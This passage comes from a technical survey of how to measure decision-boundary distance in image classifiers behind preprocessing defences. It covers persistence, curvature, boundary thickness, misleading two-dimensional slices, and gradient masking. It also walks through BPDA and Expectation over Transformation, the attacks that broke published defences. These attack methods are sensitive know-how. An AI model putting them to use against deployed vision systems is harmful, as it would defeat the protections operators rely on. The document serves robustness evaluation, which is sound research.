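Persistence replaces the walk with Gaussian noise. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) call an input x (γ, σ)-stable if at least a share γ of its noisy copies keep its label, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value. The γ-persistence of x is the largest σ* for which x is stable at every noise level below σ*. To estimate it, they start with one noise level at which x is stable and one at which it is not, then repeatedly test the level halfway between. They set γ to 0.7 and found that small changes to it made little difference.

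If the boundary is flat and lies at distance d, the share of copies that keep their label is Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share equals 0.7 when σ is about 1.9 times d. In the projection example, persistence is therefore 1.2 for both points before the defence. The defence raises it to 3.8 for (2, 0) and lowers it to 0.38 for (0.2, 0.6). Persistence correctly reflects both the gain and the loss, and computing it doesn't require gradients.

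Sampling noisy copies of an image works less well when the nearby part of the boundary is a thin spike. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about 55σ, so the copies are far from the image and almost none of them land in the part of the spike close to it. Bell and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they want to describe how an input sits within its class without searching for rare counterexamples, but an attacker searches for those counterexamples.

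Persistence is especially likely to mislead when the preprocessor is a denoiser. A preprocessor trained to remove Gaussian noise will keep the labels of noisy copies stable at higher noise levels, so persistence can rise while the adversarial distance stays the same. Bell and colleagues also report that a "background class" often appears around images. If most noisy inputs fall into one such class, images that belong to it will have high persistence however close their boundary is. They used persistence to compare natural and adversarial images, and found much lower values for the adversarial ones with large networks on MNIST and ImageNet. They did not use it to test preprocessors.

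### Curvature

Two boundaries at the same distance can have different shapes. For the boundary between classes i and j, let F be the score of i minus the score of j, so that F is zero on the boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, find the boundary point z closest to an image and compute the curvature there in a direction v that runs along the boundary:

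κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² · ‖∇F(z)‖)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of F at z. For a circle of radius R, with F = x₁² + x₂² − R², the formula gives 1/R, so a small circle has high curvature and a straight line has none. Unlike the logit margin, κ stays the same when all the scores grow by the same factor, because the factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

Near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the boundaries of two networks were almost flat in the great majority of directions and clearly curved in only a few. Fawzi and colleagues found that the same few directions recurred across images, and that the networks were most vulnerable to changes along them. Curvature was more often negative than positive, which Bell and colleagues take as a sign that each class's regions are far from convex.

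The flatness of decision boundaries helps explain why DeepFool's linear approximations work so well on ordinary networks. If a preprocessor made the boundary much more curved, DeepFool's distances would be less reliable, so curvature is a useful check on them. Curvature alone does not measure robustness. In the projection example, both boundaries are straight lines, so the curvature is zero before and after, although both distances change.

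Measuring curvature also has DeepFool's weaknesses. An attack must first find the nearest boundary point, and if it misses, the formula describes another part of the boundary. The formula also needs second derivatives, so it fails when the preprocessor rounds its input. Fawzi and colleagues applied it to networks with ordinary training and no preprocessor.

### Boundary thickness

Curvature ignores how quickly the scores change near the boundary. That is what boundary thickness measures. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, draw a straight line from a training image x_r, which the classifier labels i, to an adversarial example x_s made from it, which the classifier labels j. They then measure how much of the line lies in the zone where the classifier is undecided:

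Θ = E[ ‖x_r − x_s‖ · ∫₀¹ 1{α < p_i(x(t)) − p_j(x(t)) < β} dt ]

The point x(t) moves along the line as t goes from 0 to 1, and p_i and p_j are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the two labels. The term in braces is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With their usual settings, α = 0 and β = 0.75, the zone runs from the boundary, where the two labels are equally likely, to where one label's probability is 75 percentage points higher than the other's. They test 128 points on each line and average over 320 lines.

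Yang and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks that differed in training settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy. The average distance to the boundary did not separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones, and Yang and colleagues conclude that thickness is the better measure.

The distribution of adversarial distances determines robust accuracy, but Yang and colleagues could not compute the true distances. They used the distance along the direction of an attack, averaged over images, so their result is evidence only that this average is uninformative about robust accuracy.

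Thickness has a more serious problem with preprocessing, because it depends on the classifier's confidence. For a linear classifier with two classes, thickness is a constant divided by ‖w‖ if the line spans the whole zone. With α = 0 and β = 0.75, the constant is ln 7, or about 1.95. Dividing all the scores by ten makes the boundary ten times thicker without moving it. A preprocessor that only makes f less confident, as blurring or added noise might, can therefore thicken the boundary without increasing the distance to it.

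Thickness can also increase when a point's distance to the boundary decreases. In the projection example, multiplying the scores by ten changes the weights to (10, 30). Neither boundary moves, but the classifier is now confident enough at both points for the formula to apply. The projection increases the thickness from 0.06 to 0.19 at both points, even though it reduces one point's distance to the boundary.

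The measured thickness also depends on the choice of line. Lines between random pairs of images take less computation, but they cross the boundary at a slant, which makes it look much thicker. Yang and colleagues also describe a classifier whose output swings back and forth between two classes along the line. More swings make the classifier less robust but leave the thickness on that line unchanged. Following an adversarial direction avoids this problem if the attack stops at the first swing, which is doubtful when the pipeline's gradients are misleading. Yang and colleagues tested training methods, not preprocessing.

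### Comparing two classifiers directly

Each measurement so far describes one classifier, so a defender has to apply it to both f and g and subtract the results. Two other measurements compare a pair of classifiers in one step.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compare two classifiers by how often their labels agree. They choose three training images at random, take the plane through them and record both classifiers' labels at 2,500 points on it. The score is the share of points with the same label, averaged over 500 planes. They use real images because planes through images with shuffled pixels had nearly uniform labels, with few boundaries to compare.

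Somepalli and colleagues applied the score to different architectures and training runs. Two copies of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, agreed on 83.74% of points when they differed only in the randomness of training. With another training algorithm, they agreed on 79.81%. These figures would be a useful baseline for a preprocessing defence. If g agreed with f on 95% of points, T would have changed fewer labels than retraining f from scratch. If T is random, comparing two runs of the pipeline shows how much of the disagreement is noise.

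Agreement shows that a boundary has moved but not whether it has moved closer to a given input. In the brightness example, f switches from dark to light at 0.52 and the pipeline at 0.55, so they agree on 97% of the range from 0 to 1. They would also agree on 97% if the pipeline switched at 0.49.

The grid is also coarse. Two CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values typically differ by 0.3 are about 17 apart in L2. If the 2,500 points form a 50-by-50 grid that reaches slightly beyond the images, neighbouring points are about 0.4 apart. Most changes within the usual L2 budget of 0.5 would fall between grid points, so Somepalli and colleagues' score detects large changes better than the small ones that an attacker exploits.

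The other comparison measures the gap between two boundaries along one direction. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, call it the inter-boundary distance:

| D(f₁, x, d) − D(f₂, x, d) |

D is the distance from x in direction d at which the classifier's label changes. The measurements used three kinds of direction: towards legitimate data of another class, along an attack on f₁, and at random. The two models' boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the data. For example, a logistic regression model's boundary was about 4 from the data in the legitimate direction, and other models' boundaries were less than 1 from that boundary. Along an attack direction, a small gap between boundaries means that adversarial examples for one model will probably also fool the other, which is called transfer.

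*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) shows that an adversarial example transfers to a second model exactly when it and the clean input lie on different sides of one of that model's boundaries. Some defences deliberately make the second model's boundary differ from the unprotected model's. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) does this by transforming the second model's inputs, so that small attacks on the unprotected model transfer less often.

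The projection example shows that an attack's failure to transfer is weak evidence of robustness. From (0.2, 0.6), both boundaries are 0.63 away in the direction of f's nearest boundary, because they cross at the point reached in that direction. The inter-boundary distance is therefore zero, yet the pipeline's nearest boundary is now only 0.2 away, in another direction. From (2, 0), the pipeline's boundary is 6.3 away in the direction of f's nearest boundary, which looks like a tenfold gain, but the adversarial distance has only tripled. Computing a new attack direction for g fixes this but brings back DeepFool's difficulties with gradients.

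### Why image quality is a poor substitute

Scores that compare images before and after preprocessing do not measure where the boundary is, although they are easy to compute because they need neither an attack nor a classifier. The usual ones are PSNR, which is based on the average squared difference between two images and is higher when they are more alike, and SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. A preprocessor that does nothing gets a perfect score on both, even though it offers no protection.

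Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, tested whether quality predicts protection. They applied six kinds of preprocessing, with 14 settings in all, to the inputs of three networks, two of them compact designs for cameras and other small devices. They used FGSM to attack 500 images that all three networks classified correctly when clean, and the attacker did not know about the preprocessing.

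Rounding each colour value to 4 bits was the most successful step for ResNet50, a larger network, at the smallest attack budget. It gave correct labels for 52.23% of the attacked images, with a PSNR of 34.4 decibels. Shrinking each image to half its size and enlarging it again gave a higher PSNR of 37.4 decibels but correct labels for only 15.71%. With the two compact networks, the same 4-bit rounding gave correct labels for only 16.30% of attacked images on MobileNetV2 and 0.20% on EfficientNetB0. It also cut EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean images from 100% to 57.0%. A quality score such as PSNR can't account for these differences between networks, because they depend on the classifier f.

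Across the 14 settings, the rank correlation between PSNR and success was −0.31 for ResNet50 (p = 0.28) and 0.09 for MobileNetV2 (p = 0.76). Mukta and colleagues call this a statistical disproof of image quality as a proxy, but 14 settings are too few to support that claim. The ResNet50 result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.7 to 0.3, and the MobileNetV2 result does not exclude a moderate positive one. The study also measured accuracy under one weak attack, not distance to the boundary. A better argument against image quality as a proxy is that two changes of equal size can have opposite effects, depending on whether they move the image towards or away from the boundary.

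### The measurements side by side

| Measurement | Needs gradients? | Works when T is non-differentiable or random? | How it can be fooled | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial distance (DeepFool) | Yes | Not with rounding; a random T can end the search too early | Gradients lead away from the nearest boundary, so the distance looks large | Preprocessing and training |
| Distance within a frequency band | Yes | As for DeepFool | The distance is infinite in any band that T removes | Training, including on filtered images |
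| Distance along random directions | No | Yes, but a random T needs repeated runs at each point | The boundary is close in only a few directions | Training; images attacked to defeat a noise-and-vote defence |
| Persistence | No | Yes | T removes Gaussian noise but not adversarial changes | Natural and adversarial images, without preprocessing |
| Curvature | Yes, first and second derivatives | Not with rounding; a random T needs averaged scores | It can stay the same while distances rise or fall | Ordinary trained networks |
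| Boundary thickness | Yes, to find the adversarial example | Only if an attack that suits T supplies the example | T makes the classifier less confident | Training |
| Label agreement on planes | No | Yes, if a random T is also compared with itself | Gains and losses in distance give the same score | Training runs and architectures |
| Inter-boundary distance | Only to choose an attack direction | Yes, if the direction comes from f; a random T needs repeated runs | The boundary moves closer in a new direction | Separately trained models |
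| Image quality (PSNR, SSIM) | No | Yes | T leaves the image, and the attack, almost unchanged | Preprocessing |

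## Why can a two-dimensional slice mislead?

Studies of defences often include a picture of the boundary. This is usually a slice, a two-dimensional plane through an input, coloured by predicted class. A slice never shows the boundary closer to the input than it is, but it can easily show it dozens of times too far away.

To make a slice, a researcher chooses an image x and two directions, u₁ and u₂, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The researcher then runs the classifier on a grid of changed images

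x + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂

and colours each grid point by its label. The original image is at the centre, the boundary runs wherever two colours meet, and a point's distance from the centre is the L2 size of the change. To study a retina-inspired filter, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, used a grid of 41 by 41 points that reached 0.4 from the image along each axis. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, used 61 by 61 points and a reach of 0.35 to study JPEG compression.

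The points can also be coloured by the loss, but *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) objects that such a picture contains no explicit boundary. For example, if the true class has a probability of 0.4, the classifier is right when the other nine classes share the rest evenly and wrong when one of them has 0.5, but the usual training loss is the same in both cases.

The choice of directions can completely change how the boundary looks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reprint four slices through one network near a single image, all with equally scaled axes. The boundary is strongly curved in two slices, flat in a third, and very far from the image in the fourth, which uses random directions. They also point out that an attacker's ease in fooling a classifier depends on the distance to the boundary and not on its shape, although viewers notice the shape first.

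### Random planes

Geometry explains why the boundary looks so distant in a random plane. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the image, and let n be the unit vector pointing straight at it. A step of length t along another unit vector u gets only t·(u·n) closer, where u·n is the cosine of the angle between them. Reaching the boundary along u therefore takes a step of length d/(u·n).

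The shortest path to the boundary within a plane follows the projection of the unit normal n onto that plane. The cosine of the angle between this path and n equals the length of the projection. If that length is 0.1, the boundary appears in the slice at 10d, ten times its true distance.

The average squared length of the shadow is easy to work out. In a space with D dimensions, the squares of n's D coordinates add up to 1. No direction is special when the subspace is random, so each coordinate contributes 1/D on average, and a random subspace with m dimensions captures m/D. The shadow's length is thus roughly √(m/D), and the boundary appears at a distance of about

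d · √(D/m)

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this rule for linear classifiers and extended it to nearly flat boundaries. A slice has m = 2, so the factor is about 39 for CIFAR-10 (D = 3,072) and about 274 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (D = 150,528), a common size for ImageNet networks.

A boundary 0.1 from a CIFAR-10 image would therefore appear about 3.9 away. A picture that stops at 0.4 would be all one colour, and the classifier would look perfectly robust.

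The factor varies from plane to plane because the length of n's projection onto the plane varies. For a flat boundary and D = 3,072, it lies between 23 and 173 in 90% of random planes. Drawing more random planes hardly helps, since only about one in five million would show the boundary at less than ten times its true distance.

Slices that use a gradient are much more accurate, but they can still have large errors. A direction with a cosine of 0.2 to n is far better aligned than a random one, but it is still about 78 degrees from n, and the boundary appears along it at five times its true distance. At a cosine of 0.9, the overestimate is only about 11%.

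The factor of 39 is less certain for real networks, whose boundaries bend. The extension to curved boundaries covers 80% of random planes through a CIFAR-10 image only if the radius of curvature is more than 400,000 times d. In experiments, Fawzi and colleagues tested subspaces with as few as a hundredth of the input's dimensions, or about 31 for CIFAR-10. In the smallest of these, the average distance was 10% above the prediction for a small CIFAR-10 network and 4% above it for two ImageNet networks. They did not test planes, but Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, report that similar predictions for purely random noise, which scale with √D, were accurate for deep image classifiers.

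Two invented cases show how much curvature can matter. Suppose the region of the correct class is a ball of radius 100d, and the image lies inside it at distance d from the surface. The boundary then curves towards the image, and a typical random plane shows it at about 12d, instead of the 39d for a flat boundary. Now suppose the ball belongs to a wrong class and the image lies outside it, at distance d from the surface. A random plane will almost certainly miss the ball, however far the plot extends.

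### Other choices that change the picture

A slice that compares a classifier with and without a preprocessing step T can be biased by the choice of whose gradient sets the axes. Evans and colleagues took one axis from the loss gradient of the base classifier f, without compression, and chose a random perpendicular direction for the other. Such axes can favour the pipeline g, which applies T before f. Suppose the boundary is 0.1 from the image for both f and g, and the first axis has a cosine of 0.9 to the direction of f's boundary but only 0.2 to that of g's. If the second axis has no component along either direction, the slices show the boundaries at 0.11 and 0.5. The preprocessing appears to make the distance four and a half times larger, although the true distance is unchanged. Using g's gradient instead can put f at the same disadvantage, and this approach fails if T makes the gradient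 zero or misleading.

The plane can also lie before or after the preprocessing step. Evans and colleagues applied JPEG compression to every grid point, so their plane lies before preprocessing and shows the pipeline's boundary around the original image. Yue and colleagues preprocessed the test images first, so their plane lies after preprocessing and shows f's boundary around the anchor point T(x).

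A slice through the space of preprocessed images does not show how far an attacker has to move the input, because T may shrink or magnify the attacker's change, and the slice looks the same either way. The slice can also include images that T never produces. If T rounds colour values to eight levels, for example, almost every point in the plane has values between those levels, so no input maps to it.

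A slice shows the boundary only within the plotted range. The slices of Yue and colleagues reached 0.4 along each axis, and the correct region of an adversarially trained network filled the whole square, so its boundary could have been 0.41 or 40 away in those directions. A reach of 0.4 along each axis is less than the usual L2 budget of 0.5, and much less than the L2 length of 1.74 that the usual L-infinity budget allows. Stretching one axis also changes how curved a boundary looks. Fawzi and colleagues plotted their axes over different ranges and warned readers about it.

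Many grid points are not valid images because some of their colour values are below 0 or above 1. These values are usually clipped to 0 or 1, but the clipped image is then no longer at the place where the slice plots it. Suppose half the values in the central image are 0 and the chosen direction lowers every value equally. Clipping cancels half of the changes, so an image plotted 1.0 from the centre is only 0.71 away, and the boundary again looks farther away than it is.

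Finally, a slice can mislead through the choice of image, because it shows the surroundings of only one image and adversarial distances differ greatly between images. Evans and colleagues supplemented their pictures with averages over 100 images, such as the share of the grid with the correct label. But the network classified all 100 images correctly, and averages don't show how low the values fall for the worst images.

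### Fifty directions instead of two

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined much larger subspaces. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and looked for 50 perpendicular directions around each image in which the boundary is close. Their search was greedy:

1. Look for the smallest change that alters the label and keeps all colour values valid.
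2. Look for the smallest such change at right angles to the first.
3. Continue in the same way, keeping each new change at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.

They compared a ResNet-50 after ordinary training with the same architecture after adversarial training at an L2 budget of 0.5. They report accuracy at several L2 lengths for each of the first ten directions. Dividing those figures by the clean accuracy gives the number of images, out of 100, that the network misclassified:

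| Length of change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

After ordinary training, the boundary was within 0.25 of 89 images even in the tenth direction. The changes became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction, compared with about the twentieth after adversarial training.

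The boundaries around these images must bend, because flat boundaries could not produce this result. Once the first direction points straight at a flat boundary, every direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to that boundary and never reaches it. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, so an exact search among flat boundaries would find at most nine directions. The result is consistent with the large distances in random planes, because 50 directions span a tiny part of a 3,072-dimensional space. A random direction has only about 13% of its length within their span.

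Paiton and colleagues also tested directions between those they had found. Within subspaces of increasing size, they sampled 100 random directions and searched along each for the point where the label changes. The distance to that point usually rose smoothly between the original directions, though for a few images it rose much further. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions, rather than being isolated points or the result of sharp spikes in the boundary.

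For 50 of the images, they measured the boundary's principal curvatures, which are its curvatures along a particular set of perpendicular directions. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter as well as more distant. The boundary curved more within the subspaces from the search than within random ones, and the difference between ordinary and adversarial training was smaller in the random ones. A random slice can therefore hide the effect of a defence that works. It can also hide a change in distance. If adversarial training increases the distance to a flat boundary from 0.1 to 0.8, the distance within a typical random slice increases from about 4 to about 31, and both are far outside a picture that stops at 0.4.

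A larger network, WideResNet-70, gave similar results, and the type of training mattered much more than the architecture. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images. Many MNIST pixels are already fully black or white, which leaves less room for valid changes.

Like all distances found by an attack, these are upper bounds. For the distances between the original directions, Paiton and colleagues left out boundary points with invalid colour values. In some subspaces, this left only about 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Distant boundary points are more likely to be invalid, so the averages are probably too low. Leaving points out is still better than clipping, which changes the directions themselves. Paiton and colleagues checked two earlier methods, including the random-direction method of He,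 Li and Song, on 100 MNIST images and found that clipping had left no pair of directions exactly perpendicular.

The study did not test a preprocessing defence, so it doesn't show whether such a defence moves the boundary away in all 50 directions or only in the closest few, leaving the rest open to an attacker. The study's search also relies on gradients, so it would need changes before it could be used to test this for a defence that rounds its input.

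### What a fair slice reports

A single plane can fairly compare the classifiers before and after preprocessing if it contains both the direction found by attacking f and the direction found by attacking the whole pipeline. This plane shows each boundary at least as close as the corresponding attack found it. The attack on the pipeline has to suit T, because if it misses a nearby boundary, the slice can miss it too.

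A reader can interpret the result only if the researcher states:

- how the two directions were found, and whether they come from f or from the pipeline
- whether the plane lies before or after preprocessing
- the range and scale of both axes, with the attacker's budget marked
- what happened to invalid colour values (shading those areas is better than clipping)
- how many images the researcher examined and how they chose the ones shown
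- the shortest successful change that any attack found for each image, inside or outside the plane
- if T is random, whether the grid points share one random outcome or show an average over many.

Paiton and colleagues follow several of these rules in their slices. They mark the adversarial changes they found, shade the invalid areas and choose the vertical axis so that the plane contains the farthest boundary point they sampled in the subspace.

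Even a well-made slice can show only that a classifier is vulnerable, not that it is robust. If a slice taken before preprocessing has a wrong label at a valid point 0.2 from its centre, the adversarial distance is at most 0.2. If no wrong label appears, the boundary may still be close in a direction outside the plane, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,070 dimensions outside it. A region that looks closed in the slice may also be open in those other directions.

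A slice also cannot show all the classes that surround an image, only those whose regions cross its plane. In their 50-dimensional subspaces, Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training made the mix of nearby wrong classes more even for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

A few slices also give little information about the test set as a whole. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* instead ran DeepFool on 1,000 randomly chosen images, which gives a distribution of distances. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) proposes measuring the size of the boundary within a chosen region of the full input space. This avoids choosing a plane, but the size doesn't show how far the boundary is from the image. A region can contain a large stretch of boundary far from the image, or a small piece right beside it.

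## How can a distant boundary be told from one the attack failed to find?

When an attack on a defended pipeline fails, the boundary may be far away, or the attack may have missed a nearby one. Claiming robustness therefore requires finding out how good the attack was.

When an attack misses a nearby boundary, the usual reason is gradient masking. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) say in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that a defence masks its gradients if the gradient at an input does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. Those examples still exist. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that masking can defeat an attack without shrinking the space of harmful changes to the input.

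### Three ways to lose a gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference. Seven relied on masking caused by their own design. The paper's attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly.

The chain rule shows where the trouble arises. The gradient of the pipeline f(T(x)) is

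J_T(x)ᵀ · ∇f(T(x))

The second factor, the gradient of the base classifier at the preprocessed image, usually causes no problems. J_T(x) is the matrix of T's derivatives, which shows how each output value changes with each input value. This matrix can fail in three ways.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding is the simplest cause, and quilting is another. Numerical instability can also shatter the gradient of a step that is mathematically differentiable.

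Stochastic gradients come from a random T. One run gives the gradient for one random outcome, which may differ a lot from the gradient of the average scores.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from a T that performs many computations in sequence, such as a purifier that updates the image repeatedly. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 1,000 steps shrinks the gradient by a tenth, about 10⁻⁴⁶ of it remains, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

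A tiny gradient can also occur when the boundary is far away. If T shrinks every change within the budget, the bound r/L from the contraction argument puts the boundary far away, and the same shrinking makes the gradient small. In a masked pipeline, T looks flat at the input but changes a lot a short distance away. The gradient at a single point can't distinguish the two cases.

Checking the preprocessing step T for rounding or randomness also doesn't help much, because gradient masking can occur without either. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes severe gradient masking caused by a small network placed in front of a classifier, even though the model was fully differentiable and had no component like JPEG compression.

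### Getting a usable gradient back

Athalye and colleagues' remedy for shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real T when it computes the scores but uses a smooth stand-in for T when it computes the gradient. Many preprocessors return something close to their input, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The gradient then becomes

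∇f evaluated at T(x)

In the earlier brightness example, rounding turns an input of 0.56 into 0.6 and leaves the attack with no gradient. With the identity as the stand-in, the attack uses f's gradient at 0.6, which shows that a darker input would lower the "light" score. The attack then steps down to 0.54, which T rounds to 0.5, and the label changes.

The stand-in should be used only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the scores, the attack became many times weaker or failed entirely, because it was then targeting a different pipeline from the defended one.

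For stochastic gradients the remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which attacks the average scores. It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[f(T(x))] = E[∇f(T(x))]

The attack runs T several times at each step and averages the resulting gradients. PGD needs only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, and averaging makes that sign more reliable. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. A single run gives the correct sign only 54% of the time, but the average of 100 runs gives it 84% of the time. It is harder to tell whether averaging is enough against diffusion models.

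Another approach to vanishing gradients is to search only among images that T leaves unchanged, so the attack needs no gradient through T.

### When the stand-in is wrong

The identity works for rounding because the changes that rounding erases and the ones it magnifies roughly balance out over a whole image.

The assumption fails for other preprocessors. If T turned each image into its negative, an attack that used the identity would move in exactly the wrong direction. The error is subtler when T is a projection. In the earlier two-point example, an attack on (0.2, 0.6) that used the identity would follow f's own gradient and miss the pipeline's nearest boundary. The measured distance to the boundary would be unchanged, although the true distance had fallen by two thirds.

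Diffusion purifiers are the main practical case. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked a diffusion purifier that needs little compute, then tested the resulting images on other purifiers. When the attack used the identity in place of the first purifier's gradient, it fooled DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, on 15.8% of images. With the real gradient, it succeeded on 63.6%. The difference was smaller for a simple mean filter, at 77.6% and 94.2%.

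Wang and colleagues attribute this to how much T changes clean images. Filters and JPEG return nearly the same picture, whereas a diffusion model redraws parts of it. A large change is a reasonable warning sign, but the attack depends on how T's output changes when its input changes. A preprocessor that brightened every pixel by the same amount would be far from the identity, but its gradient would be exactly the same as the identity's.

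### Claims and re-tests

Gu and Rigazio put an autoencoder in front of their digit classifiers. The autoencoder was differentiable and did not mask the gradient, so they could run the attack through both networks. A second autoencoder, trained only to remove random noise, also made the pipeline easier to fool. They concluded that an attacker can always pass the error signal back through a preprocessing step.

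Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be both random and non-differentiable. They thought median filtering was probably weak because an attacker can differentiate through it. Image quilting and total variance minimisation met both conditions. Total variance minimisation drops pixels at random and rebuilds the simplest image that fits the remaining ones.

Athalye and colleagues used averaging against random cropping, the identity stand-in against JPEG and coarser rounding, and both together against quilting and total variance minimisation. Accuracy for the strongest defence fell from over 60% to 0% at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues considered. The defence may hold up better if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the quilting works. Carlini and colleagues accept such secrets only if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't work them out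 by querying the system.

Two other defences in the same study failed after their creators had judged the decisive attack impractical. One resized and padded each image at random, and its creators called an attack over many more random patterns "computationally impossible". EOT then reduced its accuracy to zero. The other, PixelDefend, was an early purifier that moved each image towards a more probable one. Its creators thought that differentiating through the whole process would take too much computation and that the gradients would vanish, but BPDA avoided both problems.

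Athalye and colleagues' attack only partly succeeded against Defense-GAN, which replaces a digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version finds the closest image imperfectly, which disrupted the attack and limited its success rate to 45%. So the measured robustness came from a flaw in the defence. The adversarial examples also confirm that returning every input to the data manifold would not be enough to make the classifier robust.

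Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of adversarial training below what its creators claimed, and adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* repeated the pattern six years later. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined noisy copies of an image at several resolutions with predictions from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax rescales the predictions and takes, for each class, the third-highest score across layers, so that no single layer can decide the outcome. (The network also trains on such inputs, so this is more than a preprocessing step.)

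Zhang and colleagues reproduced the defence and its accuracy of about 62% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, then strengthened the attack in stages. PGD with 500 steps lowered accuracy to 54.0%. Next they attacked a copy of the defence that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, and fed the resulting images to the real defence, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the randomness reduced it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more averaging and a different loss reduced it to 11.3%. They tested only 100 images, so the last figure could be off by several points, but that error is much smaller than the total drop of about 50 points.

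Zhang and colleagues' first version reported an even worse result because of a bug, which Fort found. The attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output, so the total change could grow to ten times the permitted size. They now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program, which is a sensible precaution for any attack.

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) re-tested two older defences, JPEG compression and BaRT, on four ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 4/255. BaRT applies a random series of blurs, noise and colour shifts. BPDA and EOT reduced accuracy with JPEG to 0% on all four classifiers, under both PGD and AutoAttack, and accuracy with BaRT to between 0 and 11%.

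| Defence | Accuracy in the earlier or weaker test | Accuracy after the stronger attack | What the stronger attack added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest of Guo and colleagues' transformations (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| *Ensemble everything everywhere* (CIFAR-10) | 62% | 11% | Attack without CrossMax, EOT, more steps |
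| *Ensemble everything everywhere* (CIFAR-100) | 48% | 14% | The same |
| JPEG (ImageNet, four classifiers, PGD) | 19–41% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| BaRT (ImageNet, four classifiers, PGD) | 23–31% | 5–11% | BPDA and EOT |

Guesmi and Shafique propose a rival defence, but this hardly matters for their JPEG result, because an attack that succeeds within its budget shows that the boundary lies within that distance. It matters more for their own defence, DRIFT, because a weak attack would make it look more robust than it is. DRIFT puts four small filters in front of a fixed classifier and trains them so that the gradients differ from one filter to another. It kept 48 to 57% accuracy under PGD with EOT.

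In one of their comparisons, on a ResNet classifier, filters trained without the disagreement terms scored 75.7% when the attack ignored the filters and 3.7% when it took them into account. With those terms, the scores were 76.2% and 53.8%. The terms make the attack harder, but they could do this either by moving the boundary or by giving the attack worse directions.

Part of the gain could be real. If four gradients have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their average is half as long, so for linear scores the boundary of the average is twice as far away. But gradients that point in different directions also make the average noisy, and such noise masks a random defence. On the same ResNet, a refined version of PGD that ignored the filters left 53.4% accuracy, slightly less than PGD with full knowledge of them, although an attack that knows the defence ought to do much better.

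Guesmi and Shafique checked for masking by comparing computed gradients with measured changes in the loss along random directions. The gradient's median length was 1.67. For an image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient's component along a random direction is only about 1/388 of its length, or 0.004. The median mismatch between the two measurements was 0.005 to 0.008, at least as large as that component. The check therefore can't rule out that DRIFT masks its gradients, though it doesn't show that it does.

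### Signs of a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should make a researcher suspicious. Each one breaks a rule that a competent attack has to obey.

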